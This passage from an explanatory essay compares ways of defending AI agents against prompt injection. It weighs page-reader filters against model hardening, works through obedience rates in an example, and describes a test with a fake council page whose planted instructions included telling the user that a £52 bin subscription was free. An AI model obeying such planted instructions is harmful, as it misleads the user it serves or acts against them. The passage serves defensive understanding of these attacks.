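Shared services can also simply break. Meunier and Major warn that if the server holding a company's keys fails, websites may be unable to verify any of that company's agents. To prevent this, they require sites to keep the keys they have already stored when the server is unreachable.

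### Infrastructure or better models

A filter in a search index or page reader covers every model that receives its output, including old models that nobody will retrain. This is a considerable advantage because models differ greatly in how easily planted text misleads them.

Hardening a model against attacks protects it wherever it reads, including in emails and private files that no search engine or web host controls. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated system, trained by trial and error, that searches for attacks on the company's browser agent so that OpenAI can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. But these fixes protect only users of the updated product.

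Suppose 10,000 agents read a planted page. 9,000 use a new model that obeys the page's instructions 1% of the time, and 1,000 use an old one that obeys them 25% of the time. On average, 90 of the new agents and 250 of the old ones obey, 340 in total. Halving the new model's rate reduces the total to 295. A page reader that halves the rate for every agent reduces it to 170.

That comparison assumes that every agent uses the page reader. In general, if a filter covers a share *q* of readings and stops a share *d* of the attacks there, the remaining harm is

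1 − *qd*

times the original, provided that the uncovered agents are no more vulnerable than the others. If only 60% of the agents use the page reader, the total is 238. Upgrading all the old agents to the new model would reduce it to 100, if their owners agreed.

Model training cannot guarantee that an agent will resist every instruction, whereas a fixed rule outside the model can reliably forbid a particular action. In Saxton's test with a fake council page, his assistant ignored all the planted instructions that reached it, but he does not rely on this. Once any part of his system has read a web page, a separate program stops that part from writing files, sending messages or running commands.

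The rule would hold even if he switched to a weaker model. But it covers only tools, so it cannot prevent the assistant from giving a wrong answer. One of his planted instructions, for example, was to tell him that a £52 bin subscription was free.
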